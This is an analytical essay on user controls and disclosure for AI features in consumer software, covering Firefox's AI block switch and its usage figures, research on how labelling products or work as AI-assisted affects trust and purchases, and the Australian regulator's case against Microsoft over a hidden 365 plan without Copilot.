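| Chatbot in the sidebar | Opens ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another chatbot beside the page |

Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains the three settings for each feature. "Available" means users can see and use the feature, and "Enabled" means they have opted in. "Blocked" hides the feature and deletes any AI model Firefox downloaded for it. The main switch, "Block AI enhancements", blocks all the features at once and stops the pop-ups that promote them.

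Users who turn on the main switch can still make exceptions. On Mozilla Connect, the company's feedback forum, one user asked for the separate controls to disappear when the main switch is on, and for AI to be off by default. Mozilla replied that some people might want to block AI in general, including future features, but keep translations.

Mozilla says that the choice stays in place after updates, and that the main switch also blocks AI features Mozilla has yet to build. In Gmail, by contrast, users' earlier consent to smart features had come to cover Gemini.

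The switch does not cover older kinds of AI that sort, rank or personalise, or anything that other companies control. Someone who blocks AI in Firefox and then searches with Google may still get an AI answer above the links, and browser add-ons can still use outside AI services. It was also unclear at first how the controls would apply to Smart Window, an assistant that can, with permission, use a person's open pages and browsing history. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, expected them to cover it by summer 2026, according to Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web*. In September Mozilla was still testing Smart Window in the United States and Canada.

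### The figures

*Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, August 2026) reports that about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch and 3 per cent turned off specific features. Enzor-DeMeo had given the same figures in a June interview reported in The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, so they probably cover the first four months at most. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1 per cent is about 2 million people.

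Enzor-DeMeo didn't say whether his figures include Firefox users on phones. Mozilla's help page describes the controls only for desktop, so if he did include phone users, the share among people who could use the switch is higher than 1 per cent. The difference would probably be small, because Firefox has about 4.3 per cent of desktop browsing worldwide and 0.6 per cent of mobile browsing.

People were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI, and most kept translation. Enzor-DeMeo suspects that the act of creating something divides people. He treats translation as ordinary machine learning in his essay, but according to Mozilla's help page, Firefox translates with generative AI. So the users who kept it were not following the technical definition of generative AI, which is unsurprising because people mean such different things by "AI".

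Other differences between the features could explain the pattern just as well. Translation does one obvious job and runs on the user's own computer. A chatbot in the sidebar takes up space and sends whatever the user types to another company. Enzor-DeMeo gave no separate figures for each feature, and even such figures would not show which difference mattered to people.

### Why so few people used it

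Few Firefox users would bother to block AI if they didn't mind it, but Enzor-DeMeo warned against concluding that they don't, citing the Pew survey on Americans' lack of confidence in companies that use AI. In a reader poll in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026), 64 per cent wanted fewer AI features, 26 per cent better controls and 2 per cent more AI. However, only 104 people voted, and people tired of AI are the most likely to open an article with that title.

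Leaving the switch alone also means less in Firefox than it would have on Instagram. Firefox's chatbot does nothing until someone opens it, so the users who, according to The Next Web, "left everything on" were not necessarily using it. Varma said that only 5 per cent of users had tried the sidebar, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*. If these figures describe the same users, at least 91 per cent had neither blocked any AI feature nor tried the chatbot. Someone in that group who opposed AI could avoid the chatbot without opening the settings.

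Many people may never have heard of the switch. If only 2 per cent of users knew about it, the 1 per cent who blocked all AI were half of those who knew, which would be a strong rejection. If 50 per cent knew, only one in 50 of them blocked it. Mozilla could help settle which is closer by publishing how many people have opened the AI controls page.

Enzor-DeMeo favours the explanation that the switch reassures people who don't use it, and concludes from the figures that having a way out "is the most important thing". Some people do feel this way. One writer on hidde.blog found most of the features sensible, had doubts about chat and summaries, and still welcomed a way to turn everything off. But reassured users and indifferent users both leave the switch alone, so the 1 per cent figure doesn't show how many people are reassured. The switch also can't reassure people who don't know it exists.

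Some of the strongest objectors may have left before the switch arrived. In *Firefox to go full AI with new CEO*, a discussion on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, one person described a painless move to Waterfox, a browser built from Firefox's code. In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) promises to keep large language models, the technology behind chatbots, out of Waterfox. Nobody has published a count of the people who left Firefox over AI. Reports put Firefox at about 200 million monthly users in both December 2025 and June 2026, but figures this rounded would not show a loss of 2 million, as many people as the entire 1 per cent.

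Others may have stayed without being counted. Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* describes using interaction data to learn how people use a feature, and users can turn much of this reporting off. People who dislike AI for privacy reasons are probably also more likely to do that. Suppose that 10 per cent of users send no data, and that 10 per cent of those have blocked all AI, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The true share would be

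0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent

which is almost double the published figure but still small. Missing data alone would have to hide a very large number of objectors to change the picture.

A vocal minority may also have driven the backlash. A month before it, Anil Dash (2025) observed that people on Mozilla's forums and on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, assume that "everyone" resists AI in their tools. His observation is a good reason not to treat a Reddit thread as a poll. Still, two million people could fill many threads, so the objectors could be numerous even if they are a small share of users.

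The number of people who used the switch also doesn't measure how many agreed with the complaints. The open letter was about what Mozilla should spend its effort on, and blocking a chatbot doesn't fix a broken function. Someone who agreed with the whole letter but saw no AI in their daily use of Firefox could leave the settings alone.

Better data could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
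|---|---|
| Users don't mind AI | People who learn about the switch still leave it alone, and report little worry either way |
| Users don't know about the switch | Many more people block AI once a message tells them how |
| The switch reassures people | People who learn about it leave it alone, but worry less than people who haven't heard of it |
| Objectors left | Unusually many people stopped using Firefox after 16 December 2025, and gave AI as the reason |
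| Objectors don't report usage data | A survey that doesn't depend on Firefox's own data finds much more blocking |
| A vocal minority drove the backlash | Few people in a random sample of users share the complaints |

Mozilla could test the top three with one experiment. It would show a message about the switch to a random group of users and an unrelated message to another group, then later ask both how worried they are about AI in Firefox. Until somebody does this, the figures support only the conclusion that few Firefox users object to its present AI features, which are easy to ignore, strongly enough to find the switch and use it.

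### What control does to people's judgement

Experiments give some support to the idea that having a choice can change how people feel even if they don't use it. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked students at an American university to fill in profiles for a campus networking site. They told some students that every profile would be published, and others that a randomly chosen half would be. The second group was less willing to answer sensitive questions, apparently because losing control over publication mattered more to them than the lower chance that anyone would read their answers.

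The random selection may have bothered students for another reason, such as making them think harder about publication. Another experiment avoided this problem by adding control instead of removing it. Students who could tick a box to permit publication revealed more than students who received no explicit choice. Brandimarte and colleagues concluded that giving people more control over releasing information can leave them more exposed, if they reveal enough in response. People seem to pay much more attention to releasing information than to what others can do with it afterwards.

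In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people similarly want control over the algorithms they use. They paid participants to predict students' scores on a maths test, using either their own judgement or a statistical model that the participants knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people who could adjust predictions by only 2 points were about as willing to use the model as people who could adjust them by 10.

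Having a small say in the result helped participants here, because it persuaded them to use a model that predicted better than they did. In Brandimarte's experiments, control encouraged people to take a risk. Control seems to make people more willing to go ahead, whether or not that is wise.

Neither team tested an off switch, which is a cruder control than a tick box or an adjustable prediction. It lets people decide whether a feature runs, but not how accurate it is or what a chatbot company does with their words. Still, the earlier surveys linked lack of control to dread, so a switch could plausibly make a feature feel safer even to people who never use the switch.

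If someone reads ten AI link previews a day and 1 per cent of them are seriously wrong, they will see a serious error about once every ten days. Learning about the switch doesn't reduce that rate unless they use it. If they feel safer and start reading 30 previews a day, they will see serious errors three times as often, even though the feature is as reliable as before.

The feeling of safety is partly justified, because a switch limits how long a bad experience can last. After one misleading preview, the user can block the feature and never see another. But that protection depends on the user noticing the error, and most people don't check AI summaries against the original. Blocking a feature also can't undo earlier use. For example, blocking the chatbot removes it from the sidebar but does not recall a medical question the user has already sent to another company.

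### Teams and WhatsApp

Microsoft took longer than Mozilla to let users turn off AI features. *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) reported on 6 July 2026 that users of Teams, Microsoft's program for work meetings and chat, would be able to turn off three AI functions: Copilot, the company's general assistant; Facilitator, which takes notes during meetings; and Recap, which summarises meetings afterwards. Microsoft changed course after a backlash, as it had with Recall.

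An off switch matters more in Teams than in Firefox, because employees usually have to use the program their employer chose, while an unhappy Firefox user can install another browser. But if one person in a meeting turns off Recap and a colleague doesn't, the colleague's summary could still include what the first person says, unless the setting applies to the whole meeting. Signal had blocked Recall for much the same reason.

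WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, offers no switch for removing its AI assistant, and the assistant's blue circle always stays on the main screen. In 2025 the company called the assistant "entirely optional", meaning that nobody has to press the circle, as quoted in the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*. In Firefox, this would be the "Available" setting, which users can change to "Blocked".

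WhatsApp has a reasonable defence, since a button that does nothing until someone presses it adds little risk. People have still kept asking how to remove the circle, so their annoyance probably comes partly from having no say, and less from fear of a particular harm.

heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* describes a WhatsApp privacy setting that stops anyone in a chat from calling on Meta AI there, but calls the setting unnecessary. Medina's *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 users still couldn't remove the assistant, but could delete their conversations with it and what they had told it.

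Because Meta offers no switch, it also has no figure comparable to Mozilla's 1 per cent. It can count the people who press the blue circle, but it can't tell from that count whether the others simply have no use for the assistant or would remove it at once.

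## Experiments on telling people that a product uses AI

A switch for turning off AI features, like Firefox's, only helps people whom the vendor has told about the AI. Vendors have a commercial reason to be wary of telling them. In experiments published since 2024, people who learned that a product or a piece of work involved AI often wanted the product less, or trusted the person behind the work less.

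### The word "AI" in a product description

In 2024, the marketing and hospitality researchers Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published a set of experiments on telling people that a product uses AI. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one of them. Participants read one of two descriptions of a smart television, identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 American adults about eight kinds of product and service, and naming AI lowered the intention to buy in all eight.

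Cicek attributes the result to emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on something. Mentioning AI lowered this trust, and people with less of it were less inclined to buy. The drop was larger for products people feel anxious about buying because a failure could cost them money or injure them. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* gives medical diagnosis tools and self-driving vehicles as examples of risky products, and vacuum cleaners and customer service as examples of safe ones.

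Not all the experiments compared mentioning AI with leaving it out. Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers labelled products either "AI-powered" or "high tech". That shows only that people are less willing to buy a product labelled "AI-powered" than one labelled "high tech", which is itself a selling phrase. The television experiment is a better guide for a vendor deciding whether to mention AI. In both experiments, people said what they would buy but spent no money.

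The university reported the direction of these effects but not their size. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) gives a better idea of the size. This meta-analysis pooled 440 comparisons from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found that, on average, people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person in the AI group was about as favourable as someone 42nd from the bottom in a comparison group of 100.

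The researchers' results page, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks the average down by period and by what the experiments measured. Negative numbers mean that people preferred the alternative to AI.

| Period | All responses | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
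| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the newest studies in the pool, which date from 2023, people judged AI to be as competent as the alternative but liked it less and chose it less often. That fits Cicek's explanation, which is about emotional trust, though the pool doesn't cover the past three years. The pool only weakly supports the idea that people react more negatively to AI when the risk is higher. The effect was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for others, a difference that could easily be chance.

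Most of the 440 comparisons also differ from Cicek's because they set AI against a human, usually an expert, rather than against the same product without the label. People preferred the expert to the AI (−0.27) but were indifferent between AI and a non-expert (0.01). An email summariser doesn't replace an expert, since the user would otherwise read the message. People also showed almost no resistance to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), compared with −0.28 for AI that acted largely by itself. Both results suggest that the label would do less harm to an email summariser than to a robot doctor.

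### Results that point the other way

The pooled effects vary so much that, if they follow a bell curve, a third of them would favour AI, so it is not surprising that some studies find a preference for it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people considered companies that used either an AI or a person to make sure the company followed moral rules. They were more willing to buy from a company that used the AI, by 5.14 to 4.64 for products that raise few moral worries and by 4.86 to 4.48 for products that raise more. Perhaps they thought an AI was less likely to bend the rules to help a friend or earn a bonus.

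*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested the effect of an "AI-assisted" label on a system without AI, using Fitts' law, a formula for how long people take to reach a target. Participants who saw the label expected to perform better, but they did not, nor did they find the task less work or the system more usable.

An AI label can apparently raise expectations of what a product can do while making people less comfortable with it, so its effect on sales would depend on which matters more for that product. Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, found that people thought a product picture eerier and the purchase riskier when the model in it was labeled as AI-generated. The harm was greater for symbolic products, which people buy partly to express who they are, and disappeared for functional ones.

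Advertising research shows a similar pattern. In *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, 358 people valued an advertisement less, and were less inclined to buy, once they knew AI had helped to make it. The size of the effect depended on their attitude to AI. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosing AI use cut the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points. This is better evidence than stated intentions because it measures behaviour. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency.

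Hollenbeck describes another negative result, for hotels and restaurants, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*. Gursoy also worked on that study, so it does not independently confirm the 2024 experiments.

An email summary probably belongs with the functional products, because people don't value it for a human touch. But a shopper who dislikes the label "AI-powered" can buy another television, while someone who dislikes it in a familiar email program may keep using the program and trust it less.

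### When a person admits to using AI

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trusted someone less after learning that this person had used AI for a task (*The transparency dilemma*, 2025). *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when the professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per cent when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent when the designer disclosed using it.

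Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not the people judging already knew about the AI. It also fell, though by less, among those who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

Schilke and Reimann think the cause is a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. People expect a professor to read the essays, so one who has a machine grade them seems to be neglecting the job, even if the marks are fair.

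In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divided legitimacy into three parts. They proposed that AI use first strikes people as unusual, which makes the person using it seem less committed to the work and less sincere, and so less trustworthy. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who admits to using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six thought this was inappropriate and explained why. One complained that the manager was "taking the easy route", and others said that her method "isn't something that is common practice".

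These written answers are weaker support for the theory than they appear. The researchers had defined one part of legitimacy for participants as being "seen as common practice" and then asked how the manager had violated it, so it is unsurprising that participants called her method uncommon. The 54 people who saw nothing wrong did not answer those questions. A separate experiment provides better evidence. People read about someone who either did or did not disclose AI use, and their ratings followed the proposed order, from unusual, to uncommitted and insincere, to less trusted.

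If this explanation is right, a software vendor should lose less trust than the professor did. It is normal for a software company to use AI, and most users would be alarmed to learn that an employee was reading their mail and writing the summaries by hand. The users themselves are more likely to lose other people's trust. Someone whose email program drafts a reply and adds a line saying so is in the professor's position, because the recipient expected a personal answer.

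### When someone else reveals it

Trust fell most when a third party exposed hidden AI use. Schilke told Ober that such exposure, for instance with an AI detector, was "the worst possible outcome". *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) therefore suggests that being open may still be the better policy.

Companies face the same choice with other kinds of bad news. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, ran three experiments in which either a company or a third party revealed something negative about the company. People trusted the company more, and were more likely to choose it, when it revealed the information itself.

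Denying AI use is riskier for a firm than saying nothing about it. In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people judged a firm that did or did not claim to use AI, and then learned whether it really did. A firm that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12 for attitude, compared with 3.39 for a firm that truthfully said it used none (d = 0.97). Intention to buy was also lower, at 1.95 compared with 3.06. Firms that falsely claimed to use AI did not see the same drops.

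That gap combines the effect of the first firm's lie with the effect of its use of AI, which some participants may have disliked anyway. Participants also always learned the truth, whereas real customers may never learn it. And a vendor that says nothing about AI, unlike the first firm, hasn't told customers anything false.

### AI that reviewers don't mention

Most people may not think much about the AI in their apps unless someone points it out. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, collected 1,484,633 American reviews of 422 popular mobile apps, written between January 2024 and January 2025. Of these apps, 200 (47.4 per cent) had AI features. A program searched each review for 74 terms, such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply", and found at least one of them in only 11.9 per cent of the reviews.

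Those two percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of reviews and the other a share of apps, and reviews of apps without AI wouldn't be expected to mention it. A more useful comparison is that only 23.7 per cent of reviews of apps with AI mentioned it, against 0.8 per cent of reviews of other apps.

Kraishan interprets this as a lack of awareness and suggests that people often adopt AI without realizing it. But a reviewer who writes only that an app keeps crashing may know that it contains AI. Word counts can also miss a complaint about "terrible suggestions" and wrongly include praise for a "smart" layout. Kraishan proposes interviews to find out whether reviewers are unaware of the AI or just consider it irrelevant.

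The share of reviews that mention AI is probably lower than 23.7 per cent for embedded AI features, because Kraishan's apps included chatbots, which are hard to review without mentioning AI. A quarter of the reviews that mentioned AI contained the word "ChatGPT".

Kraishan also concludes that people give low ratings because they notice the AI, not because it is there. His own figures don't support this. Apps with AI averaged 3.28 stars and those without averaged 3.87. When he controlled for whether a review mentioned AI, the gap shrank only from 0.59 to 0.48. The gap reversed only after he also controlled for factors such as review length, and people may write longer reviews because they are unhappy. His ratings by type of app, weighted by the number of reviews, average 3.71 with AI and 3.30 without, the opposite of his headline result. He also describes a limit of 1,000 reviews per app,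 yet reports an average of 3,518. The share of reviews mentioning AI doesn't depend on the ratings, but these errors are a reason to treat it as approximate.

Among reviews that mentioned AI and raised a concern, 34.8 per cent were about privacy or data and 22.1 per cent about errors. The Americans who imagined what could go wrong with the invented chatbot Waso had put errors ahead of privacy. The difference may come from the method. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) sorted 17,012 reviews of six AI apps by computer and checked a sample by hand. For themes such as trust and privacy, agreement between computer and people was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their program identified complaints about advertisements, logging in and price more reliably.

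### What users want to know

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used generative AI, including AI features built into other products. The interviews took place from August to October 2025 and lasted up to an hour. The researchers didn't mention security or privacy when recruiting. Twenty participants also sketched the notices and settings they would like to see.

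Ten participants said that they couldn't find usable information on security and privacy when deciding whether to start using a tool. Fourteen chose tools mainly by popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that a tool was safe. One reasoned that with a product as big as ChatGPT, any problem he had would affect everybody. Popularity is poor protection, because a leak at a popular service exposes more people. Relying on it also favours embedded features, since Gmail and Windows are among the most popular software.

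Fifteen participants had looked at official documents, but 13 only skimmed them and the other two had an AI tool summarise them. Six asked online communities or read articles. Eight doubted what they found. One man who had told ChatGPT to disregard past sessions said, "I can't really tell whether it did or not."

Three people cut back or stopped using a tool because of this uncertainty. One of them stopped signing in to ChatGPT after learning that some users' conversations had appeared in Google search results, and now asks it only general questions. Ten felt uneasy about using AI for sensitive matters such as legal problems or unpublished scripts. Others went ahead anyway, including a woman who got bored with a privacy policy and decided it would probably be fine.

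Nine participants wanted to know who could see their data, five wanted to know what a tool stored, trained on or inferred about them, and four wanted independent checks. One participant compared these checks to organic food certification and wanted both government and accredited private bodies to take part. Participants generally preferred a short summary before choosing a tool and more detailed controls afterwards, such as permission that lasts for one session.

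The interviewers spoke to only 21 people, 18 of whom used their favourite tool daily, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each wish is. They asked for wishes about security and privacy, which explains why nobody listed an error rate. When they asked more generally why people kept using a tool, 12 named the quality of its answers, and eight of those meant accuracy. People evidently care how often AI is wrong, but they have to find out by trial. Google paid for part of the research and employs one of the researchers.

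### Presence, data and failure

A vendor can tell users that an AI feature is present, what it does with their data and how often it fails. The experiments on AI labels tested almost only the first of these. Cicek's participants learned that a television contained AI, and Schilke and Reimann's learned that a person had used AI and, at most, roughly how much. In the meta-analysis, only 13 of the 440 comparisons included any explanation of the AI. The explanations made no visible difference, but 13 comparisons are too few to be conclusive.

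Evidence on the other two kinds is scattered. In Erlei and colleagues' invented shop, people avoided the AI when they knew only a range for the odds of a data leak, but not when they knew the exact odds. *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention* tested whether telling buyers about the human data behind an AI changes their intention to buy. The effect was slightly positive, though mixed, and it weakened when the researchers accounted for people's existing attitude to AI. The study did not test the effect of telling buyers what happens to their own data.

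The closest evidence on failure is from the meta-analysis, where the aversion was −0.53 when the AI did worse than the human and −0.11 when the AI did better. None of these studies gave people an error rate for a product they already used.

The difference is easier to see in three notices that an email program might show about its summaries. The figures are invented.

| What the notice covers | Sample notice | What the user can judge |
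|---|---|---|
| Presence | "AI writes the summaries above your messages." | Whether to think of the summary as a machine's work |
| Data | "We send each message to our AI servers and delete it from them within an hour. We don't train AI on your messages or use them to choose ads. If you turn summaries off, we stop sending your messages." | Who holds the messages, for how long and for what purpose, and whether the off switch stops the processing |
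| Failure | "We compared 10,000 summaries with the original emails. About 1 in 100 left out or changed something important. The rate was 1 in 30 for long conversations and 1 in 170 for other emails." | Which summaries are worth checking |

Like Cicek's shoppers, users who are told only that a product uses AI have to judge it by that term and their feelings about it. Adding that AI can make mistakes would not help much, as the research on general warnings showed.

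The data notice covers most of what the interviewed Americans asked for, but users have to trust that it is true. It would be more credible if an outside auditor had checked it, and the bids for a privacy guarantee in Erlei's experiment are weak evidence that people value such protection.

With the failure notice, users can estimate how much time they would lose by relying on a summary. Suppose that missing an important point in a long conversation about a work project would lose them an hour. At an error rate of 1 in 30, relying on the summary loses them two minutes on average, so opening the conversation is worthwhile if reading it takes less than that. For a newsletter, where a missed point might lose them five minutes and the error rate is 1 in 170, the average loss is less than two seconds. The presence notice gives users no reason to treat the two emails differently.

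Vendors can't easily measure such rates, because someone has to read both the email and the summary. They could ask volunteers to donate messages, and a test of 10,000 would place the overall rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, but only for mail like the volunteers'. Someone who gets mostly hospital letters would still not know their own rate, which is a good reason to publish rates for different kinds of message instead of a single average.

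### Why a vendor might say nothing

Schilke and Reimann warn that losing trust after disclosure encourages people to hide their use of AI and penalises those who follow the rules. How strong the temptation is depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosure costs a vendor 18 per cent of its users' trust, as it did with the investors, and that exposure by someone else costs 30 per cent, an invented figure. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below

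18 / 30 = 0.6

or 60 per cent. If the chance were only 10 per cent, exposure would have to cost ten times as much trust as disclosure to make honesty the cheaper course.

Users are much more likely to find out that a product uses AI than to learn how it handles their data or how often it fails. They can see a summary above their messages, so a vendor gains little by hiding that AI wrote it, and may even want to advertise the fact if it expects the label to make people hope for a better product. Hardly anyone outside the company can see what happens to the messages on its servers. Users who check can spot individual errors, but only the vendor can count them. Vendors therefore have the least reason to disclose data handling and error rates, the information users would find most useful.

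Competition adds to the problem. If one email vendor discloses that 1 in 100 of its summaries is seriously wrong and a rival discloses nothing, the first vendor may look worse even if the rival's rate is 1 in 50. Users could prevent this by assuming the worst of any vendor that doesn't publish its error rate, since vendors with low rates would then publish them to stand out. The interviewed Americans instead took a large number of users as reassurance, which favors the biggest vendor whether or not it discloses anything.

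The penalty for disclosure may be smaller than these experiments imply. People's aversion to AI had shrunk by the early 2020s, and most of the evidence concerns televisions, advertisements and colleagues, not features in familiar software. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will last as AI becomes more common. If everyone in a workplace or market disclosed their use of AI, people might stop treating disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing.

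A rule requiring every vendor to disclose AI use would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. All vendors might still lose a little trust, since people trusted AI users less even when disclosure was compulsory. Someone would have to enforce the rule, because Schilke and Reimann expect compulsory disclosure to work only if people fear exposure. The rule would also have to require more than a statement that a product uses AI. If it covered failure rates, it would have to settle who picks the test emails, because a vendor free to choose its own could test its summariser on short, simple messages and publish an error rate close to zero.

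## Microsoft 365 in Australia: a cheaper plan without AI that subscribers were not shown

In late 2024 Microsoft told its Australian subscribers that it was adding AI to their office software and raising the price. It did not tell them in those messages that they could keep their old plan without the AI at the old price. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, took the company to court over the omission.

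### The price rise and the missing plan

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, the email program Outlook and online storage. Home users can buy a Personal plan, or a Family plan shared with up to five other people. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft announced that it was adding its assistant Copilot to both plans in Australia and five other markets in Asia and the Pacific. Copilot drafts documents, writes spreadsheet formulas and summarises long email threads. Microsoft wrote that existing subscribers would get Copilot automatically when they updated their apps, and would pay a higher price from their next renewal.

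The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the court case, gives the old and new prices in Australian dollars. The last column shows the extra yearly cost of staying on the more expensive plan.

| Plan and billing | Old price | New price | Extra in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, yearly | $109 | $159 | $50 |
| Personal, monthly | $11 | $16 | $60 |
| Family, yearly | $139 | $179 | $40 |
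| Family, monthly | $14 | $18 | $48 |

Only the owner of a Family subscription can use Copilot, so a household of six paid the extra $40 or $48 for one person to have it.

Microsoft emailed about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically at least 30 days before their renewal date. In the email, headed "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription", Microsoft wrote that it would charge the new price unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. It listed "AI-powered features" beside secure storage among the benefits they would keep if they continued. A second email, a week before renewal, repeated that they would pay the new price unless they cancelled.

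Neither the emails nor the October announcement mentioned the Classic plans, which kept the old features and price but left out Copilot. Microsoft's shop pages did not list them either. To find them, a subscriber had to sign in, open the subscriptions section of the account and select "Cancel subscription". The offer appeared on the next page, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*.

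Some people found the Classic plan anyway. Office Watch's *Copilot comes to Microsoft 365 with many limits and a high price* advised readers to look for a Classic option if they tried to cancel. The ACCC relied heavily on reports from consumers to discover that the plan existed. A subscriber who read only Microsoft's emails and wanted to keep Word had no reason to look for it on a cancellation page.

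### What a renewal says about acceptance

To judge whether Copilot is worth its risks, a subscriber has to compare the same plan with and without it. Microsoft's emails instead presented a choice between a plan with Copilot and no Microsoft 365 at all.

An invented subscriber shows how much this matters. Suppose the programs and storage are worth $300 a year to this person, and call the worth of Copilot *c*. It counts the time Copilot saves, minus whatever the person would pay to avoid wrong summaries or an AI reading private letters, so it can be negative. On the yearly Personal plan, the subscriber's gain from each choice is:

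renewing with Copilot: 300 + *c* − 159 = 141 + *c*

switching to Classic: 300 − 109 = 191

cancelling: 0

A subscriber who knows only about renewing and cancelling will renew whenever *c* is above −141. One who also knows about Classic will choose the plan with Copilot only if *c* is above 50. So a subscriber who would pay $100 a year to be rid of Copilot, but doesn't know about Classic, still renews and looks the same in Microsoft's accounts as one who thinks Copilot is a bargain.

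The range would be even wider for people who depend more on the software. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, called the programs essential in many people's lives and said cancelling was a decision many "would not make lightly".

Starr inferred which risks people accept from what they do, which works only if they know their alternatives. Renewals from these 2.7 million subscribers would therefore be poor data for such a study. They would have been poor data even if the emails had listed the Classic plan, because many people keep whatever default a vendor sets. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that most of its 84 million consumer subscribers worldwide would now have access to Copilot, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them wanted it.

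The same announcement introduced settings for turning Copilot off in programs such as Word and Excel. These helped subscribers who worried more about the AI than the money. In the example, someone who disliked Copilot could turn it off and gain $141, which is $50 less than they would gain with Classic. Firefox's switch for blocking AI has no such cost, since Firefox is free.

The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft hid the plan on purpose to increase the uptake of Copilot, which it knew many consumers were "sceptical of". The court has not ruled on that allegation. If the ACCC proves it, Microsoft will have hidden the cheaper plan because subscribers had doubts about Copilot.

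### An apology and a refund

On 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers. It wrote that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI and had fallen short of its own standards. Its email now showed both plans and their prices. Subscribers could do nothing and stay on the plan with Copilot, or switch to Classic, the plan without it, by 31 December 2025 and get a refund of the price difference since their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

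Someone who had renewed a yearly Personal plan once at the higher price would get back $50. But the refund went only to people who received the email and acted on it within eight weeks, so subscribers who overlooked it kept paying more. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users* reports that some who acted received a faulty link.

The number who switched would be the closest thing to a measure of how many had wanted Copilot at that price, but it would be a rough one. Some people who did not want Copilot would stay on the more expensive plan out of inertia, while some who found it useful would switch because they could get back what they had already paid for it. A vendor would have learned more about what its customers thought by offering both plans at the start.

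Cass-Gottlieb welcomed the apology, but the ACCC kept the case going and is seeking penalties, compensation and orders against Microsoft.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft has also defended itself in court. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out Microsoft's arguments. The company accepts that it sent the emails and that neither they nor the October announcement mentioned Classic, but it denies that this was misleading.

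Microsoft says that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot is a brand name for a changing set of features, not a separate product added to the bundle. It also points out that, apart from currency adjustments, it had not raised these prices since the plans reached Australia more than ten years earlier. That is a fair reason for adding features and charging more, but it does not explain why the emails left out the cheaper plan.

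Microsoft's account of Classic is more of a challenge to the ACCC. Microsoft calls the plan a "retention offer", a temporary deal for customers who are already leaving, and says it would get no further AI updates and would eventually end. Companies often make such offers, and few people expect a phone company to advertise the discount it gives callers who threaten to leave. But that discount lowers the price of the product the customer was about to give up, whereas Classic, at renewal, was the product subscribers already had at the price they already paid. It would have fallen behind later, but Microsoft could have told them so in the same email.

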